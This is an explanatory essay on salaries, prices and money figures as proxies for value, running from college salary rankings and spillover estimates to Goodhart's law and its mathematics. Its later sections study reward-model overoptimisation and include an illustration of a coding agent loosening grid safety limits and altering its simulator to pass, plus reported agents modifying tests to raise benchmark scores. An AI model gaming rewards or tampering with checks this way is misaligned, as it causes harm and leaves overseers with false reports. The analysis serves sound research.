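# Salary and Financial Worth as Proxies for Value: How They Cause Harm When Built into Systems

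## What salaries and prices measure, and what they leave out

People often use salaries, prices and costs as stand-ins for value. A government may judge a degree by what its graduates earn, a health insurer may judge how ill its members are by what they cost, and a regulator may assign a sum of money to each death that a safety rule would prevent. People choose these figures because they already exist and are easy to compare. But a money figure can fail to match what it stands for, and a system that acts on the figure may then work against the purpose people chose it for.

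College advice in the United States already relies partly on salary figures. The College Scorecard, a federal website, lets students see which majors at a college lead to the highest salaries, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Feds release data on wages, debt for specific college majors*. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Education added a "lower earnings" warning to the FAFSA, the application for federal student aid. The warning appears when a student lists a college whose graduates earn less on average than people who finished only high school. These colleges enrol a little over 2 percent of undergraduates and receive more than $2 billion a year in federal student aid. In March 2026 the department reported that about 25 percent of the students who saw the warning had replaced the college on their form with another. It gave no comparable figure for students who saw no warning,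 and applicants revise their lists for many reasons, so 25 percent is an upper limit on the share who switched because of the warning.

Suppose a designer builds a course adviser that ranks every degree open to a student by average salary four years after graduation, highest first. Its goal is to steer the student towards a good education. Nobody can directly measure how good an education is, so the designer uses salary as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place. The gap is the difference between the proxy and the goal for a given course. If salaries understated the value of every course by the same amount, the gap would do no harm, since the order of the list would still be right. It does harm when it varies between courses, so that a nursing degree, for example, ranks far below a finance degree that does less good for its students and everyone else.

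Optimisation pressure is how hard the system, or the people in it, push to raise the proxy. A student who glances at the salary and then weighs up five other things applies very little, while one who always takes the top entry applies a lot, as does a college whose funding depends on its place in the list. The college might raise its average by teaching better, but it might also do so by closing its social work course or turning away applicants who look unlikely to earn much. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines act to raise it.

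Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each chose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that this prompted him to tell a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

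Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, drew a similar lesson at about the same time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that his version arguably came first. Campbell's law holds that the more a statistic counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. In one of his cases, private firms in Texarkana taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on the pupils' gains in a test, and ended up teaching the answers to particular test questions.

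Money proxies enter systems in six main ways. A ranking orders people, courses or institutions by a money figure. A threshold grants or withholds something depending on whether a figure is above or below a set level, as in the US earnings test, which withdraws federal loans from programmes whose graduates earn less than a benchmark. A price goes directly into a calculation, as when a regulator multiplies expected deaths by a sum per life. A label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict, such as next year's medical bill when the aim is to find the sickest patients. An instruction gives an AI agent a balance or a profit to maximise. Finally, a language model can absorb valuations from its training text, and its choices may then trade one person's life or time against another's at rates that nobody chose.

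### What a salary measures

*Who Set Your Wage?* (Card, 2022) describes the textbook model of the labour market, in which markets are perfectly competitive and a wage equals the worker's marginal product, the extra revenue an employer gets from having one more worker. If a bakery takes in $9,000 a week after ingredients with ten bakers and $9,800 with eleven, the eleventh baker adds $800 a week. If the bakery offered $600, a rival could offer $650 and still gain from the hire; if it offered $900, it would lose money. Competition pushes the wage to $800.

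Even in this ideal case, the wage measures only the value of one more worker to one employer, at the prices its customers can afford. It does not measure the value of the occupation as a whole. A town with plenty of nurses may gain little from one more, and so pay nurses little, even though it could not do without nursing.

The textbook model offers a respectable argument for judging colleges by their graduates' pay. Green, Orazem and Swepston, in *College quality as revealed by willingness-to-pay for college graduates*, reason that a good college should produce unusually productive graduates, that employers should compete for them, and that starting salaries should therefore show which colleges are good. But they do not use raw salaries, because many other factors affect them. Starting pay in the best-paid major exceeds pay in the worst-paid by 157 percent, so an engineering school's graduates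 will earn more than a design school's however well either school teaches. Wages are also higher on the coasts and in big cities, and some colleges admit stronger students. Once Green and colleagues adjust for majors and student ability, most of the salary difference between elite and other colleges disappears.

### What else moves pay

Employers have some power over wages. In the textbook market, a firm that cut pay by a cent would lose its whole workforce to rivals. Most real workers would stay, because changing jobs takes time and no two jobs are quite alike. Card describes a growing consensus that firms have some wage-setting power, though economists still disagree about its sources. The standard formula for such an employer is

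wage = marginal product × η / (1 + η)

where η (eta) is the percentage by which the supply of workers to the firm grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. As η grows without limit, the wage approaches the marginal product, which is the textbook case. With η at 4 the worker gets four fifths of the marginal product, and with η at 9, nine tenths. So one of two equally productive people can earn an eighth more than the other just because their employers face different competition for staff. How large the effect is in practice remains unsettled, since some estimates of η would imply profit margins that look too big to be true.

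Pay also depends on where people work. In *Location, Location, Location*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2025) use linked records of US workers and employers to separate the effect of workers' skills on pay from the effect of place. Workers' skills explain half of the earnings differences between local labour markets. Where a place raises pay, higher local costs offset all of the gain or more. Green and colleagues point out that graduates tend to find jobs near their college. A course adviser that sorted by salary would therefore favour colleges near expensive cities, and a student who followed its advice might earn more without being better off.

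Average graduate salary also depends on who the graduates are. *The Limits of Salary as a Measure of University Success*, written for The EvoLLLution by a specialist in university career services, lists personal connections, ethnicity and gender among the factors that determine job offers. It cites earnings of 73 cents for Hispanic workers and 76 cents for both Black workers and women, for each dollar the comparison group earns. These ratios also reflect differences in occupation, hours and experience, so they overstate or understate discrimination by an unknown amount. Whatever the cause, a college that admits more women or more Black students will tend to show lower average pay for reasons unrelated to its teaching. Family background also affects average pay, because students from privileged homes arrive with contacts as well as good schooling. The article concludes that a college that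 widens its intake may see its average graduate salary fall even while its graduates are moving up in the world.

An annual salary combines several things in one number, including hours worked, which are easy to forget. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) models a worker's income as productivity multiplied by hours and by a factor for how other professions raise or lower that worker's output. Over a 50-week year, someone who earns $80,000 working 60 hours a week makes about $27 an hour, while someone who earns $60,000 working 40 hours a week makes $30.

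People also give up pay for work they like. In the same model, a person chooses a profession by taking income after tax, subtracting the burden of the effort, and adding the work's nonfinancial rewards. Lockwood and colleagues call a lower-paid profession with large nonfinancial rewards a "calling". If we ignore tax and assume equal effort, someone who turns down $60,000 to teach for $45,000 shows that the other rewards of teaching are worth at least $15,000 a year to them. A salary list shows only that they earn $15,000 less.

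Lash (2016), then president of Hampshire College, complained that earnings rankings penalise colleges whose graduates go into public service, the arts, education or further study. Two thirds of Hampshire's alumni earn an advanced degree within ten years, so many of them are students when salaries are measured at six years. Lash himself would have counted as a below-average result, because six years after his first degree he was back from the Peace Corps and in law school. His examples are hand-picked success stories and cannot show how a typical Hampshire graduate fares, but his point about timing doesn't depend on them.

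### Unpaid work and spillovers

All these things move salaries away from marginal product, but even without them a salary would leave out a great deal, most obviously unpaid work. If a clerk earning $30,000 leaves the job to look after an ailing parent, the clerk's measured earnings drop to zero. If the clerk keeps the job and hires a carer for $25,000, their combined measured earnings are $55,000, though the parent gets roughly the same care. A ranking of degrees by later salary counts a graduate who is raising children as earning nothing, or omits that graduate if the data cover only people in jobs.

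The other large omission is externalities, or spillovers, which are benefits or harms to others that a price or salary does not include. A scientist who helps find a treatment earns a salary but no share of the value of the extra years patients live. Lockwood and colleagues collected economists' estimates of these effects for eleven high-skill professions, using US incomes from 2005. They expressed each profession's total spillover as a share of all income in the economy. Dividing that by the profession's own share of income gives its spillover per dollar of pay. Only five professions had a nonzero figure in the main estimates.

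| Profession | Median income | Share of all income | Spillover as share of all income | Spillover per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $113,000 | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | $85,000 | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |
| Engineering | $73,000 | 3.9% | 0.6% | $0.15 |
| Research | $62,000 | 1.8% | 16.7% | $9.28 |
| Teaching | $43,000 | 3.2% | 7.3% | $2.28 |

Ranking the professions by pay gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by spillover, the effect their work has on others. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017), the published version, keeps that general pattern, with high-paying professions harming others and low-paying ones benefiting them.

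The reliability of each figure in the table depends on how it was derived. For teaching, Lockwood and colleagues start from studies in which an extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 10.5 percent. They treat that as what a year of teaching produces across the whole economy, subtract the 3.2 percent of all income that teachers earn, and get 7.3 percent. For research, they take an estimate that medical research in 1980–2000 produced gains in length of life for which Americans would have paid 20 percent of GDP each year. GDP does not include those gains, so they divide 0.2 by 1.2 and get 16.7 percent. For finance, they take the fees that investors pay for funds that try to beat the market, subtract what passive funds would charge, and count the entire difference as waste, reasoning that stock and bond prices have become no better at predicting company earnings since 1960. The figures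 for law and engineering come from a comparison of countries' growth with their numbers of law and engineering students. That comparison cannot show whether lawyers slow growth or whether slow-growing economies train more lawyers.

Lockwood and colleagues call their estimates "highly uncertain extrapolations". Medicine, the arts, sales and real estate get zero only because the economists found no usable evidence and assumed that private bargaining removes spillovers unless someone shows otherwise. Management gets zero because the literature is split. On one view, executives' pay comes partly at shareholders' expense, and management's spillover is −7.7 percent of all income, a bigger harm than that of finance and law together. The research estimate varies just as widely. Counting only the benefit that universities bring to nearby firms puts it at 2.7 percent, or about $1.50 per dollar earned,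 which would place research below teaching but still well above engineering.

*Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, converts the estimates in a 2016 draft of the same paper into dollars per job: about +$950,000 a year for a researcher, +$131,000 for a teacher and −$104,000 for someone in finance. It advises readers not to take these figures literally. Its author thinks true spillovers are probably closer to zero, and adds that one more person entering a profession changes less than the average suggests, because returns diminish and an extra applicant does not create a whole extra job. Even so, the author guesses that a more careful study would leave the professions in much the same order. That seems right. The sizes are close to guesswork, but the finding that pay does not line up with benefit to others is rather better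 supported.

A further weakness is that these estimates also measure value in money. The 7.3 percent figure for teaching counts only what schooling adds to pupils' later pay, so it corrects one salary proxy with another and leaves out whether pupils become better citizens or happier people. The research figure is based on what people would pay for longer lives. The table therefore shows how far salaries fail to reflect the benefits that economists can express in money, but it doesn't cover other benefits.

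Lockwood and colleagues calculated the income tax that would best draw talented people towards professions with good spillovers, and found that it would raise welfare by only 1.2 percent compared with no income tax. A subsidy aimed at research professions would raise welfare more than 40 times as much, though that figure depends heavily on their large estimate of the spillovers from research. The income tax achieves little because people with the same income can have very different effects on others, and a rule that depends only on income has to treat them alike. The same reasoning applies to any salary ranking or threshold.

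### Why willingness to pay depends on wealth

Prices distort value in a separate way. Economists commonly value a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get it. That amount depends on both how much the person wants the benefit and how much money they have.

A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income, so that a 1 percent raise adds the same amount to anyone's welfare, rich or poor. Now take some small benefit, a quieter street for instance, that adds 0.01 to welfare on this scale. A person with income *y* will pay up to the sum *w* at which buying the benefit leaves welfare exactly where it was:

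ln(*y* − *w*) + 0.01 = ln(*y*), which gives *w* = *y* × (1 − e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.00995 × *y*

Someone with an income of $20,000 would pay about $199 for a quiet street, and someone with an income of $200,000 would pay about $1,990, although the quiet does each of them the same amount of good. A planner who adds up willingness to pay will choose to quiet a street where one person lives on $200,000 over a street where nine people live on $20,000 each, because the nine together would pay only $1,791.

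The factor of ten follows from the logarithm, which is an assumption. If the value of an extra dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square of income, the factor for small benefits is 100. There would be no distortion if a dollar did the same good for everyone, but hardly anyone believes it does. Economists who add up dollar amounts without weighting them by income usually reply that taxes and benefits can deal with inequality separately. That reply works if someone actually compensates the nine people on the noisy street, but a system that allocates things by willingness to pay does not compensate them by itself.

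The same arithmetic applies when regulators price small risks of death, a practice that also faces an older objection that some goods should have no price. It affects the table of spillovers too, where the largest figure, the one for research, is based on what Americans would pay for longer life. The same extra years would have counted for much less in a country a tenth as rich.

### The case for money measures

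The alternatives to money measures have their own problems, and Green and colleagues discuss several for colleges. Grades and graduation rates are not comparable across colleges, because colleges differ in how they grade and whom they admit. Only some subjects have licensing exams. Rankings that combine many factors depend on weights that reflect their creators' preferences. Money measures, by contrast, use the same unit for every subject, whether physics or hotel management.

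Financial data also tends to exist already. Lockwood and colleagues could describe the incomes of twelve groups of workers, from artists to lawyers, using tax returns and a government survey of employers. The Department of Education based its FAFSA warning on data it already held, so it didn't first have to design a test of educational quality.

Salaries are also expensive to fake. A $70,000 salary costs an employer $70,000, whereas a favourable survey answer costs nothing. Green and colleagues report that colleges send promotional material to the administrators who score them for reputation, and that some universities have admitted falsifying data to climb the rankings. But a college that cannot forge salaries can still raise its average by choosing different students, as the imaginary college above did.

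Perhaps the strongest argument for using wages and prices to measure value is that they reflect what people choose when something is at stake for them. An expert panel may judge a course worthless while employers compete for its graduates, and the panel is not obviously right. The argument is most convincing when the people choosing have similar means and bear the consequences themselves. It is weakest when the benefit goes to third parties, as with research, or when some of the people affected have very little money to spend.

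Low pay also matters to graduates in its own right. A writer for PayScale, which sells pay data and so has an interest in the question, argued in HuffPost that colleges already put a price on education when they charge for it, and that students who borrow deserve to know what they are likely to earn. Before getting a first job offer in 1998, at $28,000, the writer had never been told what newspaper reporters earned. Even the EvoLLLution article, which argues against salary as a measure of success, accepts that graduates should be able to repay their debts. Total student debt in the United States is close to $1.7 trillion. PayScale's writer also expects that students will still choose art and social work when they can see the salaries. Some surely will, but the number who dropped a college after seeing the FAFSA warning suggests that such figures may affect students' choices more than the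 writer expects.

People can also do good by donating part of their salary. 80,000 Hours estimates that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does about 80 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American. On that estimate, someone who earns $100,000 and gives a tenth of it to the foundation creates about $800,000 of social value a year, nearly as much as the researcher in 80,000 Hours' table. This gives generous people a reason to care about pay, but few people give a tenth, so it is a poor reason for a course adviser to rank everyone by salary.

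Salary is a close measure of whether a graduate can pay the rent and the loan. Extra salary also matters more when pay is low. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a raise from $20,000 to $30,000 adds more than four times as much welfare as a raise from $100,000 to $110,000. A warning about very low pay is therefore more likely to reflect what students care about than a list that ranks a $110,000 salary above a $100,000 one, even when both use the same data. The FAFSA warning is weaker than it could be because it uses one average for a whole college. When the department first published figures for individual majors, it called whole-college averages "fairly meaningless".

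## How optimising a measure separates it from its goal

Several mathematical accounts of Goodhart's law start from one equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the proxy measure, G is the goal, and ξ (xi) is the gap between them. The designer of a course adviser that ranks degrees by salary knows M for each degree, but not G or ξ. The top-ranked degree may have a high G, a high ξ, or some of both.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the resulting failures into four types, which often occur together. In the regressional type, whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal type, selection goes so far that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal type, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the adversarial type, people with their own aims exploit the proxy.

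### Selecting on noise

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If a degree scores M = 3, its expected goal value is

E[G | M = 3] = 3 × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

On average, half of the high score is gap, so a student who expects the full 3 will be disappointed. Selecting by score still helps, because an expected value of 1.5 is far better than the average degree's 0, and a degree that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It treats this type as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule, which the formula above applies, corrects for the noise.

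The correction matters most when some measures are noisier than others. Average pay varies more for a degree with twenty graduates a year than for one with two thousand. Suppose a small degree scores 4 with a gap variance of 4, and a large degree scores 3 with a gap variance of 1. The small degree's expected goal value is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, and the large degree's is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, yet a ranking by M puts the small degree first.

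### When a few errors are very large

These results depend on the bell curve's thin tails. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. If instead the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³, about half of the values above 4 also exceed 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

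Incomes and investment returns often follow this pattern, since a few are enormous. If 49 graduates of a degree each earn $50,000 and one earns $5 million, the average is $149,000, an amount none of them earns.

In a made-up example of how such errors affect selection, a million options have goal values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The measure is exactly right for 999 in every 1,000 options and 10 too high for the other one, regardless of its goal value.

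| Options kept | Number kept | Of which errors | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| M above 0 | 500,500 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| M above 2 | 23,700 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| M above 3 | 2,350 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| M above 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0 |

Mild selection works well. Strict selection keeps almost nothing except the errors, and the average returns to where it began. (A true heavy tail has errors of every size, but over this range a single large size gives the same pattern.)

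*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the gap between the measure and the goal follows a power law. As selection tightens, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the value with no selection. During the drop, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top options. This happens because a poorer option needs a larger gap to pass the selection threshold, and under a power law, gaps tend to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to that size. The very highest scores therefore tend to go to the poorer options.

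El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough limit on how selective one should be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few social measures come close to that. The limit is specific to this setting. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm starts only when selecting about the top one in four million.

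Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes by what happens as the threshold for M rises.

| Outcome | Definition | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays correlated with G, and expected G goes to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent thin-tailed gap |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but expected G still goes to its maximum | Normal goal, normal gap |
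| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum | Thin-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed gap |
| Strong | Expected G goes to its minimum | Thin-tailed goal, heavy-tailed gap that is largest where G is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" more loosely, for any negative correlation among the top scorers. Under the newer definitions, their evenly spread goal is a weak case because it ends at its average rather than its minimum.

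In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, the goal has an average of 1, and the gap between the measure and the goal tends to be large where the goal is small. In one version, the expected goal is roughly 1/*m*² for high thresholds *m*, or about 1/400 at a threshold of 20. Something similar could happen with pay if much of the best-paid work made money at other people's expense, as Lockwood and colleagues' estimates suggest for finance.

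Whether the gap between a measure and its goal is independent of the goal matters as much as how heavy the gap's tails are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove for a broad class of distributions that an independent gap with a much heavier tail than the goal wipes out the gain from selection. They also prove that if an independent gap has thin enough tails and the goal has no upper bound, the goal's expected value can grow without limit. Readers of an earlier version, the online post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected to the name, and one argued that ending up back at the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. That seems right when the gap is independent, because selection can then waste effort but cannot push the goal's expected value below its average. Selection can lower it below that average only if the gap depends on the goal.

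Such dependence can arise even from making a measure more accurate. If a goal has variance 1 and the gap is independent and normal with variance 4, an option that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 2. Suppose someone then makes the measure perfectly accurate for every option with a goal value above 1 or below −1, but leaves the errors in the middle alone. Almost every option that scores 10 now comes from the middle, so its expected goal value is below 1. Removing error from the best and worst options has made selection worse, and Kwa and colleagues use this case to warn that results which rely on thin tails are fragile.

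### Effort that nobody measures

A proxy can also fail without any noise. Suppose a college has ten hours of staff time for each student. It spends *x* hours on things that raise starting pay, such as interview coaching, and *y* hours on everything else it teaches. Let the total value be √*x* + √*y*. The square roots mean that the first hour spent on either does more good than the tenth. The college's funding depends only on pay, so the proxy is √*x*.

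| Hours on pay (*x*) | Hours on the rest (*y*) | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the college starts by ignoring pay, rewarding pay increases the value until the hours are evenly split. After that, each hour the college shifts toward pay raises the proxy and lowers the value. Shifting all the remaining hours raises the proxy by 41 percent and cuts the value by 29 percent from their levels at the even split. The gap here is −√*y*, so it shrinks to zero in the bottom row. An auditor who compared the proxy with the true value there would find a perfect match, even though the value is at its minimum.

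The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a weak bonus or a flat salary can be better for the employer even if the measurements are accurate. George Baker's work on performance measures, from 1992 on, implies that a measure should be judged by whether the actions that raise it also raise value, not by its correlation with value. At the even split, an extra hour of coaching would add as much value as an extra hour of teaching, but only the coaching would raise the proxy.

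*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends the argument to machines and to any number of features. In its model, a person values several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but increasing it uses more of a fixed supply of resources. The paper proves that if the machine reaches a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

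Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the designers specify only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.07 for each of the specified features, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, value rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever pair of features the designers chose.

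According to a second theorem, the eventual loss has no limit under a technical condition called compactness, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, he describes a world with two features whose sum is the true value, where neither can fall below zero and the proxy counts only one. Optimising the proxy ends at a true value of about 4.25. Someone who starts with 3 of each feature, a total of 6, loses, while someone who starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, gains, although the condition holds in both cases. Neth considers the condition too strong because it excludes any world with a limit to how bad things can get. He still thinks that proxies often fail, and proposes other conditions to explain when.

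A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* instead criticised the model's budget, under which improving one feature never makes another easier to improve. But teaching students to write clearly may help both their pay and everything else they do. The objection is strong for colleges that still have many such improvements to make, but weaker for a college that has already made them and is still under pressure to raise graduates' pay.

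Omitted features can cause extremal failures, and so can a single wrong estimate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated designers choosing a recommendation algorithm while underestimating how much past content shifts a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction, which is high by the standards of social statistics. The algorithm that came top on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 in real satisfaction, while the best candidate would have scored 56,539 in real satisfaction. The simulation used a toy model with invented settings.

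Using money as a measure creates a further problem, because people mostly want it for what it can buy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at a useful intermediate state or go on to the real goal. Suppose the agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal but needs 100 steps before it can reach it again, an average of 10 points a step. If the designer wrongly assigns even 50 points a step to the intermediate state, the agent earns most by staying there forever, because the error is small next to 1,000 points but recurs at every step. A reward for holding money could have the same effect on an agent that was supposed to spend it.

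### Raising the score without the goal

In the first example, with its two normal distributions, degrees with one more point of M had on average half a point more of G. A college that took this as cause and effect would expect raising M by 2 points to raise G by 1. But if it raises M by helping graduates find jobs in expensive cities, the whole increase is in ξ and G does not change. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type. The comparison between degrees was accurate, but it did not show what would happen if someone raised pay in this way.

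Deliberate gaming, the adversarial type, is worse because the gap between the measure and the goal then depends on the reward. Suppose five colleges have goal values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an honest measure reports these correctly. A funder announces a prize for the highest score. The weakest college cannot win honestly, so it adds 5 to its score by dropping low earners from its figures. The scores are now 6, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the worst college wins the prize. If weak colleges have the most to gain from cheating, the gap will be largest where the goal value is lowest, which is the same dependence that produces the strong form of Goodhart's law.

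### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have seen a proxy diverge from its goal when training language models. Developers often collect human comparisons of answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it, using the score as a proxy for human approval.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. Its score served as the true score, which the researchers could track alongside the proxy score. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. The paper also describes a causal failure. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.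 The paper warns against extrapolating from its results, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Later work has complicated the explanation. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed. By their own theorem, independent errors with thin tails should not have made the true score fall. They conclude that the errors were probably not independent, and that answers that score much too high tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2022 experiments might have had them.

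They also found a weakness in a common safeguard. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, a statistical distance between two patterns of behaviour. Suppose one kind of answer wrongly scores a million points. A model that gives it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by about 1,000. If errors are heavy-tailed, such answers are not rare enough for the penalty to prevent this. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the loss by using a stricter distance, chi-squared divergence, though this also restricts how much a model can improve on its starting point.

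Capping the score is a simpler fix, but it doesn't always work well when the score is money. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading agent rewarded for its profit. Profits are heavy-tailed, but the large gains and losses are real. If the designer caps the reward in both directions, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Capable optimisers and short instructions

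How much a proxy misleads also depends on how capable the agent pursuing it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed proxy causes catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe.

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who has a true preference score for every outcome and gives an agent a proxy fixed in advance. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses whatever maximises the proxy. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is an agent that acts at random, which is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is an agent that expertly pursues an unrelated goal, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between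 these baselines.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must carry to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*))]

Here *v* is the safety threshold, *e* is roughly the value of expertly pursuing an unrelated goal, and *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The bracketed term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*a* appears because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must in effect list many alternatives.

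With *v* = 0.5, *e* = 0.001 and *a* at one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much, so the claim that safety needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on much more extreme numbers. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But an instruction like "maximise profit" takes only about 120 bits, so under the theorem's assumptions it would not meet even the 4-million-bit bound.

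Those assumptions are demanding. The theorem assumes that preferences for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells the agent nothing about the next. Human preferences are not independent in this way. An extension groups outcomes into clusters and assumes the agent generalises perfectly within each cluster but not between them. The bound keeps its form, but *a* is now the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. If a capable agent can always reach one broad cluster, *a* is 1 and the huge multiplier disappears. The multiplier stays as large as before if a cluster is no easier to reach than its individual outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is the case, but only by assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

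The model also assumes that the proxy is fixed before the agent acts and that the agent maximises it exactly. Real designers can watch what the agent does and revise the proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model with frozen parameters does not explicitly maximise anything when people use it, and they leave open whether such models behave as if they did.

In their illustration, which is plausible even without the theorem, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Researchers have already reported agents that modify software tests to raise their benchmark results, a kind of manipulation that the models of 2022 were incapable of.

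In the same work, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem about limited agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. These agents weigh the proxy score against a penalty for straying from harmless default behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the default. The theorem does not apply to every proxy, so it does not guarantee that a safe and useful level exists for someone who has already chosen salary or profit, and it does not identify that level.

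Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the measure and the goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Their claim about the turning point seems sound for any goal that people can't measure. Their further claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is the plausible default is harder to accept, because the proofs behind it cover only a handful of distributions.

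### When a proxy stays useful

Even a quite bad proxy can work for mild selection. In the table of a million options, keeping every option with a score above zero raised the average goal value to 0.8. All 1,000 errors got through, but they had little effect because they made up only 0.2 percent of the options kept. For the same reason, a student can more safely use salaries to rule out a few degrees than to find the best one. This works only if the bottom of the list is reasonably accurate, and a list that counts graduates who are raising children as earning nothing has its largest errors there.

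When people try to raise a proxy, such as the average pay of a college's graduates, it can stay closer to the goal if the things that raise it also raise the goal, or if something stops the unmeasured part of the goal from falling far. For example, a college that must teach a full curriculum whatever its graduates earn has fewer resources to divert into interview coaching. The risk also depends on who knows about the measure and what they can gain from it. Every college has a reason to change its salary figures if a funding formula uses them, but none does if a researcher only studies them privately.

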